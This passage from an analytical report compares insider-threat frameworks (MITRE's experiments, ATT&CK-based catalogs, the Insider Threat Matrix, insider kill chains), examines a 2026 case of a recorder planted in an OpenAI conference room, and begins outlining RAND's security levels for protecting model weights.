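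The large number of sequences is also a reason not to treat the result as proof that order is useless. With millions of sequences and at most a few hundred participants, many sequences probably occurred in very few people. If only two people performed a sequence, both would be malicious a quarter of the time by chance, so even a sequence that did distinguish malicious participants wouldn't stand out.

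MITRE recommends looking for combinations of specific higher-risk activities, regardless of order, because its results for sequences were poor. Combinations might do better because the same activities can occur in many orders. Three activities can occur in six orders, and five can occur in 120. If 12 thieves all do A, B and C, spread evenly over the six orders, a detector that looks for one order finds two thieves, while one that ignores order finds all 12.

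A combination of activities still needs a time limit, and MITRE says more research is needed to set one. Suppose an honest employee does each of three activities on 5 percent of working days, independently. The chance of doing all three on one day is 0.05³, so a company with 10,000 such employees would get about one false alarm a day. Over 20 working days, the chance of doing each activity at least once is 64 percent, and the chance of doing all three is about 26 percent. A detector with a one-month window would flag about 2,600 honest people. A short window would produce fewer false alarms but could miss someone like Ding, who spread his uploads over almost a year.

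The sequence test examined small events in computer logs, and one stage of a kill chain may contain thousands of them. It did not test whether insiders collect data before exfiltrating it, which they necessarily do. The 2021 task required every participant, including the benign ones, to search for, collect and exfiltrate data, so going through those stages is not a sign of malice.

Broad stages can still help a company decide where to put its controls. MITRE's advice to look for risky activity *before* exfiltration assumes some order. MITRE's *FITRE*, an assessment of insider risk in remote work, refers to "specific stages of insider attacks". The test covered only computer activity, so it can't rule out a typical order in the rest of an employee's life, such as a job offer followed by a resignation.

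### Assigned motives and unpublished indicators

MITRE's *Top Cyber Pro* quotes Deanna Caputo, who leads the team, as saying that all its research uses "real employees, in real environments, using real systems". But the participants' malice wasn't real, since they had permission to take part and weren't risking prison or betraying colleagues. Fear might make a real thief more careful or clumsier than a volunteer, and the experiments can't show which.

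Caputo and colleagues write that in the first experiment it took considerable effort and repetition to make participants understand why their role mattered. Most then engaged fully, but the researchers had to exclude a few who guessed the hypotheses or did not complete the study properly. Participants had a week to finish, whereas a real employee can wait for months, take a little at a time or give up the idea.

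The task may limit the results more than the fact that participants were acting. They had to search for information, while CERT's typical IP thief takes what they already work on. An engineer who uses a model's weights every day knows where they are, so indicators based on searching would detect little. These indicators should work better against someone asked by a competitor to take material from other projects, or against the recruits of CERT's "ambitious leader".

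The participants may not represent other workforces either. The first experiment used MITRE's own staff, and MITRE says each later one took place on a live corporate network but doesn't name the employer. An AI developer's researchers may routinely copy large files and write scripts that open thousands of documents, which could look malicious at a company where most people write reports. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments are hard to generalize from and encourage others to repeat them.

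Others can't easily do so, because the team does not publish most of its research, according to MITRE's *Media & Publications* page. MITRE cites its sponsors' sensitivities and the risk of helping adversaries. That risk is a good reason to withhold a list of evasion techniques, but a weaker reason to withhold error rates. MITRE says its combinations of indicators have "exceedingly low" rates of false alarms and misses compared with single indicators, but gives no figures. Without them, outsiders can't work out how many false alarms a company with very few thieves would get.

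### A restricted framework and an open catalog

MITRE (2024) writes in its description of the Insider Threat Framework Initiative that "threat frameworks for external adversaries do not work for insider threat." It argues that malicious insiders know how to use an organization's own processes, hide harmful activity inside legitimate work, and do some things that involve no computer and break no rule. A framework for insiders must therefore cover physical, organizational and human behavior as well as computer activity.

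The experiments support part of this claim. MITRE says monitoring data shows that outsiders who use an employee's stolen account behave differently from the real employee, which is a good reason to have separate detection rules for the two. But the published summaries include no detailed comparison with ATT&CK, such as a count of how many of the 100 exfiltration and evasion techniques ATT&CK already lists.

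The team also criticizes a popular model made for insiders, the "Critical Pathway to Insider Risk," which describes how personal vulnerabilities and stress can lead to a harmful act. MITRE says nobody has validated the model for prediction, and that companies can't use it to detect malicious insiders or give employees risk scores. MITRE's objection to external frameworks is thus partly that they lack supporting data, which could also be true of a framework written for insiders.

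MITRE's alternative began with a request from a large financial organization in 2018, according to *MITRE Pushes to Launch New Insider Threat Framework*. Companies and government agencies send MITRE closed cases of both honest mistakes and malicious acts, with some sending five and others hundreds. In a laboratory with no connection to outside networks, behavioral scientists and engineers put the cases into a common structure, code them by hand and look for patterns across industries or the whole country.

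The team plans to offer free licenses for the finished framework to vetted leaders of insider threat programs who need to know, and will not make it public. Caputo hoped to have it ready by the end of 2024, but MITRE (2026) still listed it under "Coming Soon!" in June 2026. Security teams therefore can't yet compare it with the ATT&CK-based catalog, and most outside researchers may never be able to.

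The best defense of the ATT&CK-based catalog is that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense sets out only to list what insiders have done on computer systems. ATT&CK's name for a technique still applies when a real insider uses it, even though MITRE created ATT&CK with outsiders in mind. The suspects the Center studied also had real motives, unlike MITRE's volunteers. Anyone can download the catalog and point out its mistakes.

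The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has added facts about each suspect's job, which partly answers the complaint about ignoring people. It also acknowledges that ATT&CK's mitigations and data sources "have been validated in terms of external actors" and says it is still checking them for insiders.

The two teams are mostly answering different questions. An investigator can use ATT&CK to describe a theft in terms that other companies will understand, but this doesn't help spot the thief beforehand, because the same techniques appear in the logs of honest colleagues. The MITRE team's criticism is strongest against a company that treats the catalog as a list of alarms, or assumes that a control against outsiders will work equally well on staff. It is weaker against using the catalog as a shared vocabulary.

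Despite the blunt language, MITRE and the Center both want evidence from many cases, and both warn against building a program around the last famous insider. Their data could also be complementary. Researchers could use the Center's timestamped case files to test broader sequences than the 2023 analysis did, such as whether insiders who gather files in one place usually wait before sending them out. MITRE says it can compare malicious activity with an organization's normal baseline in its laboratory, a comparison the Center's cases lack.

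## The Insider Threat Matrix and kill chains rewritten for insiders

MITRE won't publish its insider framework, and the Center's ATT&CK-based catalog leaves out why an insider acts. The Insider Threat Matrix, launched in 2024, is open to everyone and covers motives as well as techniques. Other researchers and companies have kept the idea of a chain but replaced Lockheed Martin's seven stages with ones that suit insiders. Both approaches cover what the original stages omit, although a security team can rarely observe a motive before the theft.

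### An open catalog by two investigators

James Weston and Joshua Beaman created the Matrix. Weston, formerly of London's Metropolitan Police, managed forensics and investigations at a telecommunications company, and Beaman founded the training company Security Blue Team. According to *Framework for Mapping Insider Threat Launches* (Boyle, 2024), they borrowed terms from policing and wanted teams to link their detection rules to the Matrix, as many already do with ATT&CK.

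In Proofpoint's September 2025 interview *The Insider Threat Matrix™*, the two founders explain how the catalog grows. Practitioners send in suggestions, and a small team of experienced investigators reviews them, adapts them to the Matrix's terminology and credits the contributors by name. Forscie, which Weston co-founded, maintains the catalog and publishes each version on GitHub, so anyone can see what has changed.

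Sponsors fund the Matrix. Above Security (2026) announced in April that it had taken the first of six yearly sponsor places, and Proofpoint became a sponsor later in the year. Both companies sell insider-threat products, and Above's refer to the Matrix. Proofpoint says that Forscie governs the Matrix independently and keeps it neutral between vendors. Even so, Weston's praise for Above's "world-class" capabilities in the company's press release is a little awkward for a neutral catalog.

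### Five headings

The Matrix sorts its entries under motive, means, preparation, infringement and anti-forensics. *Insider analysis*, an online guide for people who investigate security alerts, paraphrases what falls under each. The table compares one of the guide's examples from each heading with what ATT&CK would probably record.

| Heading | Example | What ATT&CK would record |
|---|---|---|
| Motive: why the person acts | Resentment after a demotion | Nothing, since its tactics are the goals of actions and not a person's reasons |
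| Means: the access and knowledge they already have | Permissions left over from a previous team | The use of a valid account, but not why it can open so much |
| Preparation: steps before the harmful act | Breaking small rules on purpose to learn what triggers an alarm | The separate actions, but not their purpose |
| Infringement: the harmful act | Using the account of a colleague who is on vacation | The use of a valid account |
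| Anti-forensics: hiding the act | Writing a plausible business reason for the access | Deleted logs or disguised files, but not an invented reason |

The examples for means and infringement are the most useful for choosing controls because they distinguish an account's owner from someone borrowing the account, which the Center's catalog doesn't do.

The founders also suggest using entries to find gaps in controls and to write detection rules. The guide gives some detection advice, such as comparing an account's activity with what its owner should be doing that week. Some of that advice is doubtful. The guide recommends alerts for sensitive access at night and on weekends, but MITRE, drawing on its experiments, advises against treating unusual hours as a warning sign unless they are extreme.

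The guide says that computer logs rarely help identify motives and that signs usually come from personnel staff or from changes in how someone lives. A SOC can't write a detection rule for resentment and can only ask whether others in the company have noticed it, so the motive heading depends on people outside the security team in a way the other four mostly don't.

### More than 800 entries

The Matrix has more than 800 entries, compared with 70 in the Center's catalog. Proofpoint calls this breadth the Matrix's greatest strength and also "the reason many organizations struggle to put it into practice." An analyst who spent one working day per entry checking the existing controls and writing a rule would need more than three years to finish.

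Weston and Beaman say that reviewers check submissions for consistency, but unlike the Center, they don't mention a minimum number of cases or a measure of frequency. A team therefore can't start with the most common entries.

The founders advise teams to begin by mapping their own recent incidents, and new programs to look at frequent minor policy violations. This is sensible for ordinary data loss but helps less with a rare and very damaging theft, because an AI developer that has never caught anyone stealing weights has no such incident to map. Proofpoint's advice to begin with the losses that would hurt most, such as intellectual property or source code, suits that developer better.

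Proofpoint also reports that one customer cut the number of people its analysts had to review by 97 percent. The customer linked its alarms to the Matrix and looked for behavior across three to five "articles" (apparently the Matrix's word for its headings) instead of reacting to single infringements. Proofpoint doesn't say how many of the people dropped from review were real threats, so we can't tell whether the shorter list still included them.

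Such a filter works best against someone who prepares carefully and then cleans up. An engineer who copies one file they already use, and doesn't try to hide it, might show up only under means and infringement. The means category adds little in that case, since every colleague with the same job has the same access.

### From Reidy's four stages to sixteen

Patrick Reidy's own insider chain, from his 2013 talk, had four stages:

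1. recruitment or a tipping point
2. search and reconnaissance
3. acquisition and collection
4. exfiltration or another harmful action

*Sisäpiiriuhkan hyökkäysketju* ("Insider threat kill chain"; Ihanus, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, reports that Reidy treated hiding as something insiders do throughout. The thesis also traces how others have used Reidy's idea.

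The research company G-Research used about 50 case descriptions to expand the four stages into eight headings, arranged like ATT&CK. One new heading, "aftermath", covers changes in behavior after the act, such as unusual spending. Alongside real cases from a CERT book, G-Research's *InsiderMatrix v1.1* (2021) cites the comedy film *Office Space* for an employee who discovers access to assets by accident. A fictional case can suggest what to look for, but it isn't evidence that real insiders behave that way.

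Ihanus started with 128 public cases, nearly all from three sources: 65 from a US Defense Department training center, 38 from CERT's book and 23 from the Justice Department. After removing 24 that were accidental or unrelated to information security, Ihanus read the remaining 104 and marked which stages each contained. Most of the possible stages came from the Unified Kill Chain, an 18-stage model that Paul Pols published in 2017 after merging ATT&CK's tactics with Lockheed Martin's chain and later attempts to improve it. Ihanus added three stages from G-Research and ATT&CK, and created a fourth for delivering stolen information to a third party.

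The thesis's results table records no external reconnaissance, initial access, or command and control in any of the 104 cases. This is the best count so far supporting the claim that insiders skip the opening stages. The Center's catalog seems to conflict with it, since it has entries under both reconnaissance and initial access, but part of the difference comes from labeling. An ordinary login can count as initial access in ATT&CK, while Ihanus recorded searches inside the organization under a separate stage for finding targets.

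The table marks 16 stages as present, not the 17 stated in the text. Of the 16, Lockheed Martin's chain lacks 11, G-Research's matrix 8, ATT&CK 6 and the Unified Kill Chain 3. The count of 11 is too high, because Ihanus treats exfiltration as missing from Lockheed Martin's chain, while Hutchins and colleagues write that it usually takes place in their last stage. Any model with a few broad stages will do badly on this kind of count against one with many narrow stages.

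Ihanus's chain includes all 16, so it meets the thesis's requirement of covering more than the earlier models. This was expected, because the chain was built from those cases. Ihanus also tried it on another case, in which foreign officials bribed a social media administrator for users' private data. The new chain covered every step, but G-Research's older matrix missed only the delivery to the officials.

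### A looser order

Ihanus's chain begins with recruitment or a tipping point, followed by preparation. The insider then either takes information out and delivers it, or damages a system. No case in the sample included both. The insider hides their activity throughout, changes in behavior may follow, and an insider who wants more can return to an earlier stage.

An analyst picks the stages that apply to a case, because almost no attack has all 16. Optional stages make the chain more accurate but less useful for choosing controls. For example, blocking the theft of colleagues' passwords stops only the insiders who need those passwords, and most stages are optional in the same way.

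The order is also less certain than it appears in the diagram. Ihanus found that nearly every case began with the insider becoming motivated. But a deliberate theft implies that the thief wanted something, so a reader can infer this stage from the theft without any evidence of when it happened. Ihanus acknowledges that the analysis often recorded collection on similar grounds, because a thief must have gathered the information somehow.

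Delivery is the most useful addition. Stolen data may still be recoverable after it leaves the network. One insider in the sample was caught on the way to hand over information he or she had already taken out. Ding's main batch of files sat in his personal account for months, and the order requiring Li to hand over his devices was an attempt to act at the same point. The delay may matter less with model weights, because a thief with suitable hardware can run the model without delivering it to anyone.

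### DTEX's five steps

DTEX, which took part in MITRE's 2021 experiment, has a shorter chain: reconnaissance, circumvention, aggregation, obfuscation and exfiltration. It says that these steps appear in nearly all insider attacks and that its analysts derived them from thousands of investigations and incidents, but it gives no counts and doesn't explain how it chose the steps. MITRE criticizes some existing insider frameworks for relying on little or poor data, and readers can't tell whether that criticism applies to DTEX's chain.

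"Nearly all" is hard to believe for insider attacks in general. A saboteur who wipes a server doesn't need to exfiltrate anything. The claim is more plausible for thefts, but CERT's typical thief of intellectual property takes files they already work on, so they may not need to search for anything or circumvent any controls. The steps describe a cautious thief who has to search for material. DTEX may see many such thieves, since companies probably call in investigators more often for difficult cases than for simple ones.

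DTEX also uses the chain to sell its product, arguing that rival tools detect only one or a few of the steps while its own covers all five. The underlying point is reasonable, because a tool that monitors only exfiltration can't show how the insider gathered the files. But all five steps concern handling data. Whitty and colleagues found that thieves of intellectual property also traveled overseas, gave presentations and approached several organizations. Ding did at least two of these things, and none of them fits neatly into DTEX's steps.

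Whitty and colleagues recommend paying attention to sequences of events rather than anomalies alone, even though they found many pathways. MITRE's sequence test doesn't contradict this advice, because it covered only small computer events. But a detector that requires DTEX's five steps in a row would miss some insiders. Li allegedly renamed files before uploading them and also deleted logs, so "obfuscation" would describe at least two separate alleged acts.

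### The case for keeping the original chain

Saxena and colleagues argued in *Impact and Key Challenges of Insider Threats on Organizations and Critical Businesses* (2020) that the original kill chain is still useful for understanding insiders.

Ihanus's cases give this view some support. Stages such as delivering a tool, exploiting a flaw and keeping a hidden foothold were rare, but they occurred. One insider agreed to give documents to a police agent posing as a foreign intelligence officer, and planned software that would let him download files undetected by the employer's security system. Lockheed Martin's table has controls for that kind of insider, and a company would be wrong to discard them because insiders already have access.

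Lockheed Martin's chain covers little of another kind of insider case. An employee returned from a sabbatical to a new role, downloaded trade secrets, and persuaded the IT department to grant wider access in order to download more. The employee passed data to a competitor, resigned when an internal investigation began, and founded a company with a colleague. Ihanus identified seven stages in this case and counts none of them as part of the chain. Exfiltration should count, but the chain still has no stage for persuading the IT department to widen access. Requiring a manager's approval at that point might have prevented the second round of downloads.

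### Psychology, opportunity and steps

In *Understanding Insider Threat* (2014), Nurse, Buckley and colleagues tried to put the person, the organization and the attack into one diagram. They began with 80 cases from CERT, the news and a British government security center, noted recurring themes, and proposed links between them. They kept a link if it held in roughly 70 percent of the cases. Then they tested and refined the result on 99 more cases they had collected themselves.

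Eight elements of the framework describe how likely someone is to attack: a triggering event, personality, past behavior, psychological state, attitude to work, skills, opportunity and motivation. An event such as a refused promotion affects the person's psychological state, which may produce a motive. The researchers don't say how strong any element has to be before someone acts, and they did not design the framework to predict attacks.

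They use the kill chain only for the steps of a particular attack. In their example, an insider works out which colleague can open the wanted files, pressures that colleague for a password, uses it, copies the files to portable media and deletes the logs. Each step has its own target and weakness, such as unblocked portable media. Some steps can overlap, as when an insider courts a rival company while still collecting material.

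This is probably the best way to keep a chain, because the order applies only to one attack and no other insider has to follow it. A team can write out several plausible attacks on the same asset and look for a weakness they share, which leads more directly to a control than a universal list of stages does.

The psychological elements are harder to turn into controls. One of Nurse and colleagues' cases is a tax office manager who issued more than 200 fraudulent checks over 18 years. Their framework records a traumatic childhood, gambling, a need for money, and paper records that were easy to alter because she had persuaded her superiors to keep her department out of a new computer system. Ihanus includes what looks like the same case and codes it mainly as manipulation of other people, evasion and damage. Nurse and colleagues explain the fraud much better, but an employer could have acted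 on the paper records without knowing about her childhood.

### Motives known afterward

Nurse and colleagues also counted how often their 179 cases contained each kind of information.

| Element | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Motivation | 90% |
| Triggering event | 87% |
| Psychological state | 78% |
| Worrying physical behavior, such as intimidating colleagues | 37% |
| Personality | 32% |
| Attitude to work | 31% |
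| Past behavior | 11% |
| Worrying computer behavior | 8% |

Motive looks easy to observe here because these are reports of known attacks, and the figures for the top three rows include cases where the researchers could easily infer it. Once an engineer has taken files to a competitor, "competitive advantage" is an obvious motive, but a month earlier the same engineer might have looked ambitious or a little bored.

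As the bottom row shows, only about 14 of the 179 cases recorded worrying computer behavior, so a framework built from them will cover anger in much more detail than activity in logs. The Center's catalog has the opposite problem because it relies on logs.

Collecting better data on motives in advance is hard. Nurse and colleagues point out that people who are already breaking rules may not answer a personality survey honestly. Less stable traits need a qualified person to interpret them, and many companies don't employ one. Coworkers can report what they notice, but their reports may be subjective or pure guesswork.

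Means is a much better addition for most security teams. A company can list who can open a file, which permissions nobody needs any more, and who could borrow an administrator's account. It can do this without knowing what any of these people want, and it can remove unnecessary permissions without accusing anyone.

### The cost of a file on motives

Suppose a company of 10,000 people has ten thieves. At any time, 2,000 employees have debts, a divorce, a refused promotion or an open grievance, and eight of the thieves are among them. Someone in that group is 16 times as likely to be a thief as someone outside it, so knowing who is in the group helps predict theft. But if the security team keeps a file on everyone in the group, it will hold private details about 1,992 honest employees and still miss two thieves.

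The lists of warning signs make this worse by including behavior that a company should welcome. *Insider analysis* includes arguing against monitoring tools and complaining about controls, although it treats these as concerning only when the employee also tries to disable the controls. G-Research, citing a CERT case, includes having one's security concerns ignored in its list of possible tipping points. An employer that applied this entry carelessly would start watching the people who report its security flaws, and they would soon stop reporting them.

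The Matrix's founders define an insider threat as someone who intends to cause harm or is likely to, and apply the term to people whose "actions, motivations, or circumstances present a credible risk." Read literally, this lets an employer call someone a threat for their circumstances alone. An investigator may take "threat" to mean only that the person has a motive, while a manager who sees the word in a file may think of dismissal. Ihanus warns that behavior by itself is a poor basis for dismissing people or cutting their access, and that a badly judged punishment can do more harm than the risk it was meant to reduce.

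The law may also limit what a company collects. Nurse and colleagues note that under the UK's Data Protection Act, an organization could use personal data only for the purposes it had specified, so it would have to tell employees about monitoring. They expect some employees to resent the monitoring as an invasion of privacy or a sign of distrust. That resentment could feed the monitoring loop in CERT's causal models.

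Motive does matter after an incident. *Insider analysis* describes a marketing team that turned confidential documents into images and sent them to a client. The images got past the company's data loss prevention and exposed the records of 3,200 customers. The technique resembles Ding's screenshots, but the investigators found no malice. The team was trying to get its work done, and the approved way of sharing files added an average of 27 minutes to each exchange. The company cut that to four minutes, and compliance improved. If it had assumed a motive from the technique, it might have punished the team and left the slow system in place.

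A company can get most of this benefit without keeping a file on everyone. Managers and personnel staff can offer help with debts or grievances, as Nurse and colleagues suggest, without passing the details to the security team. The security team can wait to ask about motive until it finds a specific act, such as an upload to a personal account. If 50 employees a year make such uploads and six of them are stealing, investigators look into the circumstances of 50 people instead of 2,000. The upload has already happened by then, so this works only if the company can block the transfer or recover the files.

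## The recording device found at OpenAI in 2026

On September 30, 2026, staff at OpenAI found an audio recorder behind the television in a conference room that executives use. It was plugged into the television's USB port. Nine days later the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company, who has pleaded not guilty. Ding copied files and xAI accuses Li of doing the same, so both cases depend on computer logs. In the OpenAI case, the alleged target was conversation, and most of the alleged acts took place in corridors and meeting rooms.

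### The allegations

According to the complaint, as summarized in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. About six weeks before the recorder was installed, he allegedly questioned an AI agent that OpenAI staff use for work. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he asked which meeting rooms held six or more people and where external partners usually met. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that he also asked about building addresses and calendars.

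Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, and the complaint says Alfozan had no authority to enter it. Cameras elsewhere in the offices showed him near the room in September, on half a dozen occasions according to ABC News or on ten different days according to Gioino. OpenAI determined that someone installed the recorder on about September 28. Footage showed him near the room from 2:18 to 6:30 that afternoon, but there was no camera inside to show who plugged the recorder in. Prosecutors also say he used an AI chatbot to develop the recorder, through an account linked to his wife. They have not charged her.

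After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room. According to the FBI, it recorded Alfozan checking behind the television on October 5. The same day, he allegedly left a bag in a printer room, where security staff searched it and found his wallet, his ID and a second recorder. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI fired him.

It is still unclear whether the first recorder captured any conversation. OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card but could not recover or decrypt any files. The charge is one count under the federal Wiretap Act, which carries a maximum of five years in prison and also covers an attempt.

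OpenAI said on October 13 that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had inappropriately accessed or exfiltrated model weights, source code or customer data. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) paraphrased this as saying that none of these were taken, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made. The FBI was still investigating.

### Two bail rulings and no stated motive

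The complaint does not allege spying, and as of mid-October nobody had alleged that a foreign government directed Alfozan. Prosecutors then raised his Saudi connections in a memo arguing against bail, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). They wrote that he was in "frequent communication" with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him to an AI venture, and that a Saudi military official had paid for Alfozan's wife and son to fly out the day after his arrest. They did not say in the memo what he wanted the recordings for.

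On October 19, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear in court and ordered him held without bail, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Prosecutors said at the time that they might bring more charges, as Deccan Chronicle's *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026) noted.

Five weeks later, on November 24, Tse changed his mind and allowed Alfozan to leave jail on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and orders to stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense had argued that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" of trade secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that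 the defense was wrongly assuming the investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The trial is due to start in January 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

The case fits poorly with models that start from motive, because nobody has publicly alleged one. Alfozan's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). "Suspicious foreign travel" is among CERT's most common concerning behaviors, and Alfozan held one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12. But his lawyers say he bought them more than two weeks before the alleged installation, so that the family could spend his paternity leave there after the birth of their son. A security team that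 saw only the booking could not have told whether the trip was suspicious or planned for family leave.

CERT's 30-day review of departing staff would not have helped either, because Alfozan had not resigned. According to prosecutors, he had told his Saudi contact that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested. A review of copied files also would not have found a recorder.

### A better fit for the kill chain than Ding's theft

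Ding's theft lacked five of the seven stages in Lockheed Martin's kill chain, but most of those five have at least a rough physical counterpart in the allegations against Alfozan.

| Stage | Alleged counterpart |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Questions about rooms and calendars, and visits to the area |
| Weaponization | Development of a recorder |
| Delivery | Bringing it into the office |
| Exploitation | No software flaw, but entry to a room without authority |
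| Installation | Plugging it in behind the television |
| Command and control | Unclear |
| Actions on objectives | Recording, if it worked |

The stages fit partly because they are being read loosely. Hutchins and colleagues had malware in mind, and stages this broad would match almost any burglary. The comparison is still closer than it was for Ding's PDFs, which only packaged the documents. Like a trojan, a hidden recorder stays at the target and collects information while the person who put it there is somewhere else.

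The fit is better because Alfozan was an outsider to that room. He could enter the building and use the company's work tools, but he allegedly wanted something his job did not give him. Ding already had permission to read most of what he took. How many of the early stages an insider needs therefore depends on what they are after. The same engineer could skip nearly all of them to copy a project file but need most of them to overhear the board.

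The controls in Lockheed Martin's table are much less useful here than the stages, because the boundary was that of a room, not a network. A firewall or an antivirus program can't detect who walks through a door. Of the 22 entries, "vigilant user" is the closest to what worked, although Hutchins and colleagues meant someone who spots a malicious email. An audit log could preserve the questions put to the work agent. Most of the other entries would matter only if the recorder had tried to use OpenAI's network or computers.

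Reidy's remark that "No rules are being broken!" fits only the beginning of the alleged scheme. Employees are allowed to ask which rooms hold six people, and often do when planning meetings. Entering the executive room without authority or leaving a recorder there would break a rule, and a company can act on either violation without guessing what the person intends.

### Catalog entries for a hidden recorder

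ATT&CK has names that seem to fit several of the alleged acts. The matches below are an interpretation, and the last column gives the likely heading in the Insider Threat Matrix.

| Alleged act | Closest ATT&CK technique | Fit | Matrix heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about buildings, rooms and calendars | Gather Victim Org Information | Partial; written for outsiders researching a target | Preparation |
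| Developing a recorder | Develop Capabilities | Partial; mainly about malware and exploits | Preparation |
| Entering the room | None | | Preparation or infringement |
| Plugging in the recorder | Hardware Additions | Poor; a way into a computer or network | Infringement |
| Recording conversations | Audio Capture | Poor; uses a computer's own microphone or software | Infringement |
| Encrypting the recordings, if he did | Archive Collected Data | Good, but on a card the company's sensors can't see | Anti-forensics |

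Audio Capture can mislead because its name matches what the conference room recorder did. A SOC can look for the technique by checking which programs on a company computer open the microphone. The recorder was a separate device, so a team could have a working detection rule, mark the technique as covered, and have no way of noticing the recorder.

In the first row, ATT&CK's "pre-compromise" advice on Gather Victim Org Information also doesn't help when an employee gets the information by asking the company's own work agent.

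The Center for Threat-Informed Defense limits its insider catalog to actions that a SOC could observe. The questions to the work agent could go in, but the unauthorized entry and the recording would probably stay out. A submission would then describe an employee who asked about meeting rooms, which is one of the least alarming parts of the case. The Matrix does better because its headings don't depend on whether a computer was involved. But a heading only identifies the part an act plays, so a team would still have to decide who checks behind the televisions.

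This gap matters beyond one unusual case because insiders in CERT's cases also commonly took information out on paper or by word of mouth. Some of an AI developer's know-how comes up only in conversation, and according to the complaint, meetings in this room often covered proprietary research and product plans. Someone listening to a meeting might learn how the next model works, though they couldn't get the weights that way.

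### How OpenAI found the recorder and a suspect

People in the office found the device behind the television, apparently about two days after someone installed it. It is unclear whether they were sweeping the room for bugs, trying to fix the screen, or doing something else. The difference matters to other companies that want to find such devices, because they can schedule sweeps but can't rely on chance discoveries.

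OpenAI says its own AI models helped it understand the device and where it came from, and so identify the employee who planted it. The company hasn't explained what the models did, and it has a reason to credit them because it sells them. The published evidence against Alfozan is mostly camera footage, chatbot records and the contents of a bag.

The September footage is weak evidence on its own. Ten days near the room would be nearly half of the month's 21 working days, which is suspicious for someone who works on another floor but not for someone whose desk is around the corner. The questions to the work agent are weak evidence for much the same reason.

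Questions to the agent about meeting rooms and time spent near the executive room are more useful as evidence after a recorder is found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 people work in the offices, that 20 percent of them ask the agent about meeting rooms over two months, and that 5 percent are near the executive room on ten days of a month. If the two are independent, 50 people do both. An alarm that flagged 50 people a month, nearly all of them innocent, would soon annoy everyone, but 50 is few enough to check after the discovery. Gioino asked OpenAI whether Alfozan's questions had alerted it before the discovery and had received no reply by the time the article appeared.

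The camera that OpenAI added afterward narrowed the search much further. Someone has to collect a recorder that stores its recordings, so whoever planted one has a reason to come back, and the company needed to watch only one television. The camera resembles the decoy in the last row of Lockheed Martin's table because it depends on the suspect not knowing that the defenders know about the recorder. The footage of October 5 is also more specific than the footage from September, since few people without access to a room have a reason to look behind its television.

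The allegation about the second recorder is probably the most damaging, because the recorder was in a bag with Alfozan's wallet and ID. But the bag was unattended, so the defense may ask who else could have opened it. Searching lost property is a reasonable precaution, but this discovery depended a lot on chance, and companies shouldn't rely on suspects forgetting their bags.

None of these measures kept the recorder out of the room. The rule about who could reserve the room evidently did not stop other people from entering, and a lock that opened only for the badges of people allowed to reserve it would have been a more direct control. The work agent could also decline to discuss rooms that the employee asking can't book. This would barely inconvenience honest staff, but someone who works in the building could still learn where the executives meet by looking through the glass.

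Regular sweeps limit the damage when the lock fails. If staff search a room once a week and never miss anything, a recorder planted at a random time stays there for three and a half days on average and seven at most. Executives may discuss a lot in that time, so a search just before the most sensitive meetings would be better. OpenAI said it had evidence that Alfozan planned to place devices elsewhere in the office, which is a reason to search more than one room.

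## Deriving controls for model weights that employees may use

Researchers and engineers run, adjust and study models every day, so a developer has to let them use the weights while making it hard for them to leave with a copy. Locking employees out is easier when their work doesn't require access. A lock on OpenAI's executive conference room, for example, would have kept most employees out without slowing anyone's work.

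### From attack vectors to security levels

To derive its controls, RAND (2024) sorted 38 ways of stealing weights, which it calls attack vectors, into nine categories instead of working through the stages of an attack. The categories cover people, suppliers and physical access as well as software.

RAND then defined five groups of attackers by their resources, from hobbyists to the most capable states. Experts rated each vector's feasibility for each group from 1 to 5, and a score above 1 meant that the group could plausibly use the vector. RAND generally placed controls against a vector in the security level meant to stop the weakest group that could use it.

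This method suits insiders better than a kill chain does, because no control depends on the attacker having completed an earlier step. But it still fits employees poorly. RAND groups disgruntled employees with criminal hackers and terrorists, and each score reflects whichever member of the group is best at that attack, so a developer can't use the scores to judge what an employee with access could do. None of the 38 vectors simply describes an employee copying a file they are allowed to open. "Bribes and cooperation" comes closest, since it includes people with their own agenda, but its description is mostly about an outsider who recruits them. The poor fit may be partly because only two of the 32 experts interviewed specialized in insider threats.

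The security levels deal with insiders more directly. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Meant to stop | Main demands concerning people with access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant groups of employees, and a log of who opened the weights |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; logs that nobody can edit |
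| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Caps on the number of people with access, restricted interfaces, approval by a second person, an insider threat program |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, logs protected by hardware, no phones near the weights |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone; weights on an isolated network or in sealed devices |

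A developer at level 2 would have encrypted storage, hardware security keys and outside testers, but its whole development team could still have access to the weights. RAND states that level 2 doesn't cover insider threats and calls them "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level". In 2024, it judged that nobody could yet achieve level 5, the highest level.

### Using the weights without reading the file

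At level 3, even authorized users no longer open the weights file directly. RAND suggests three kinds of access:

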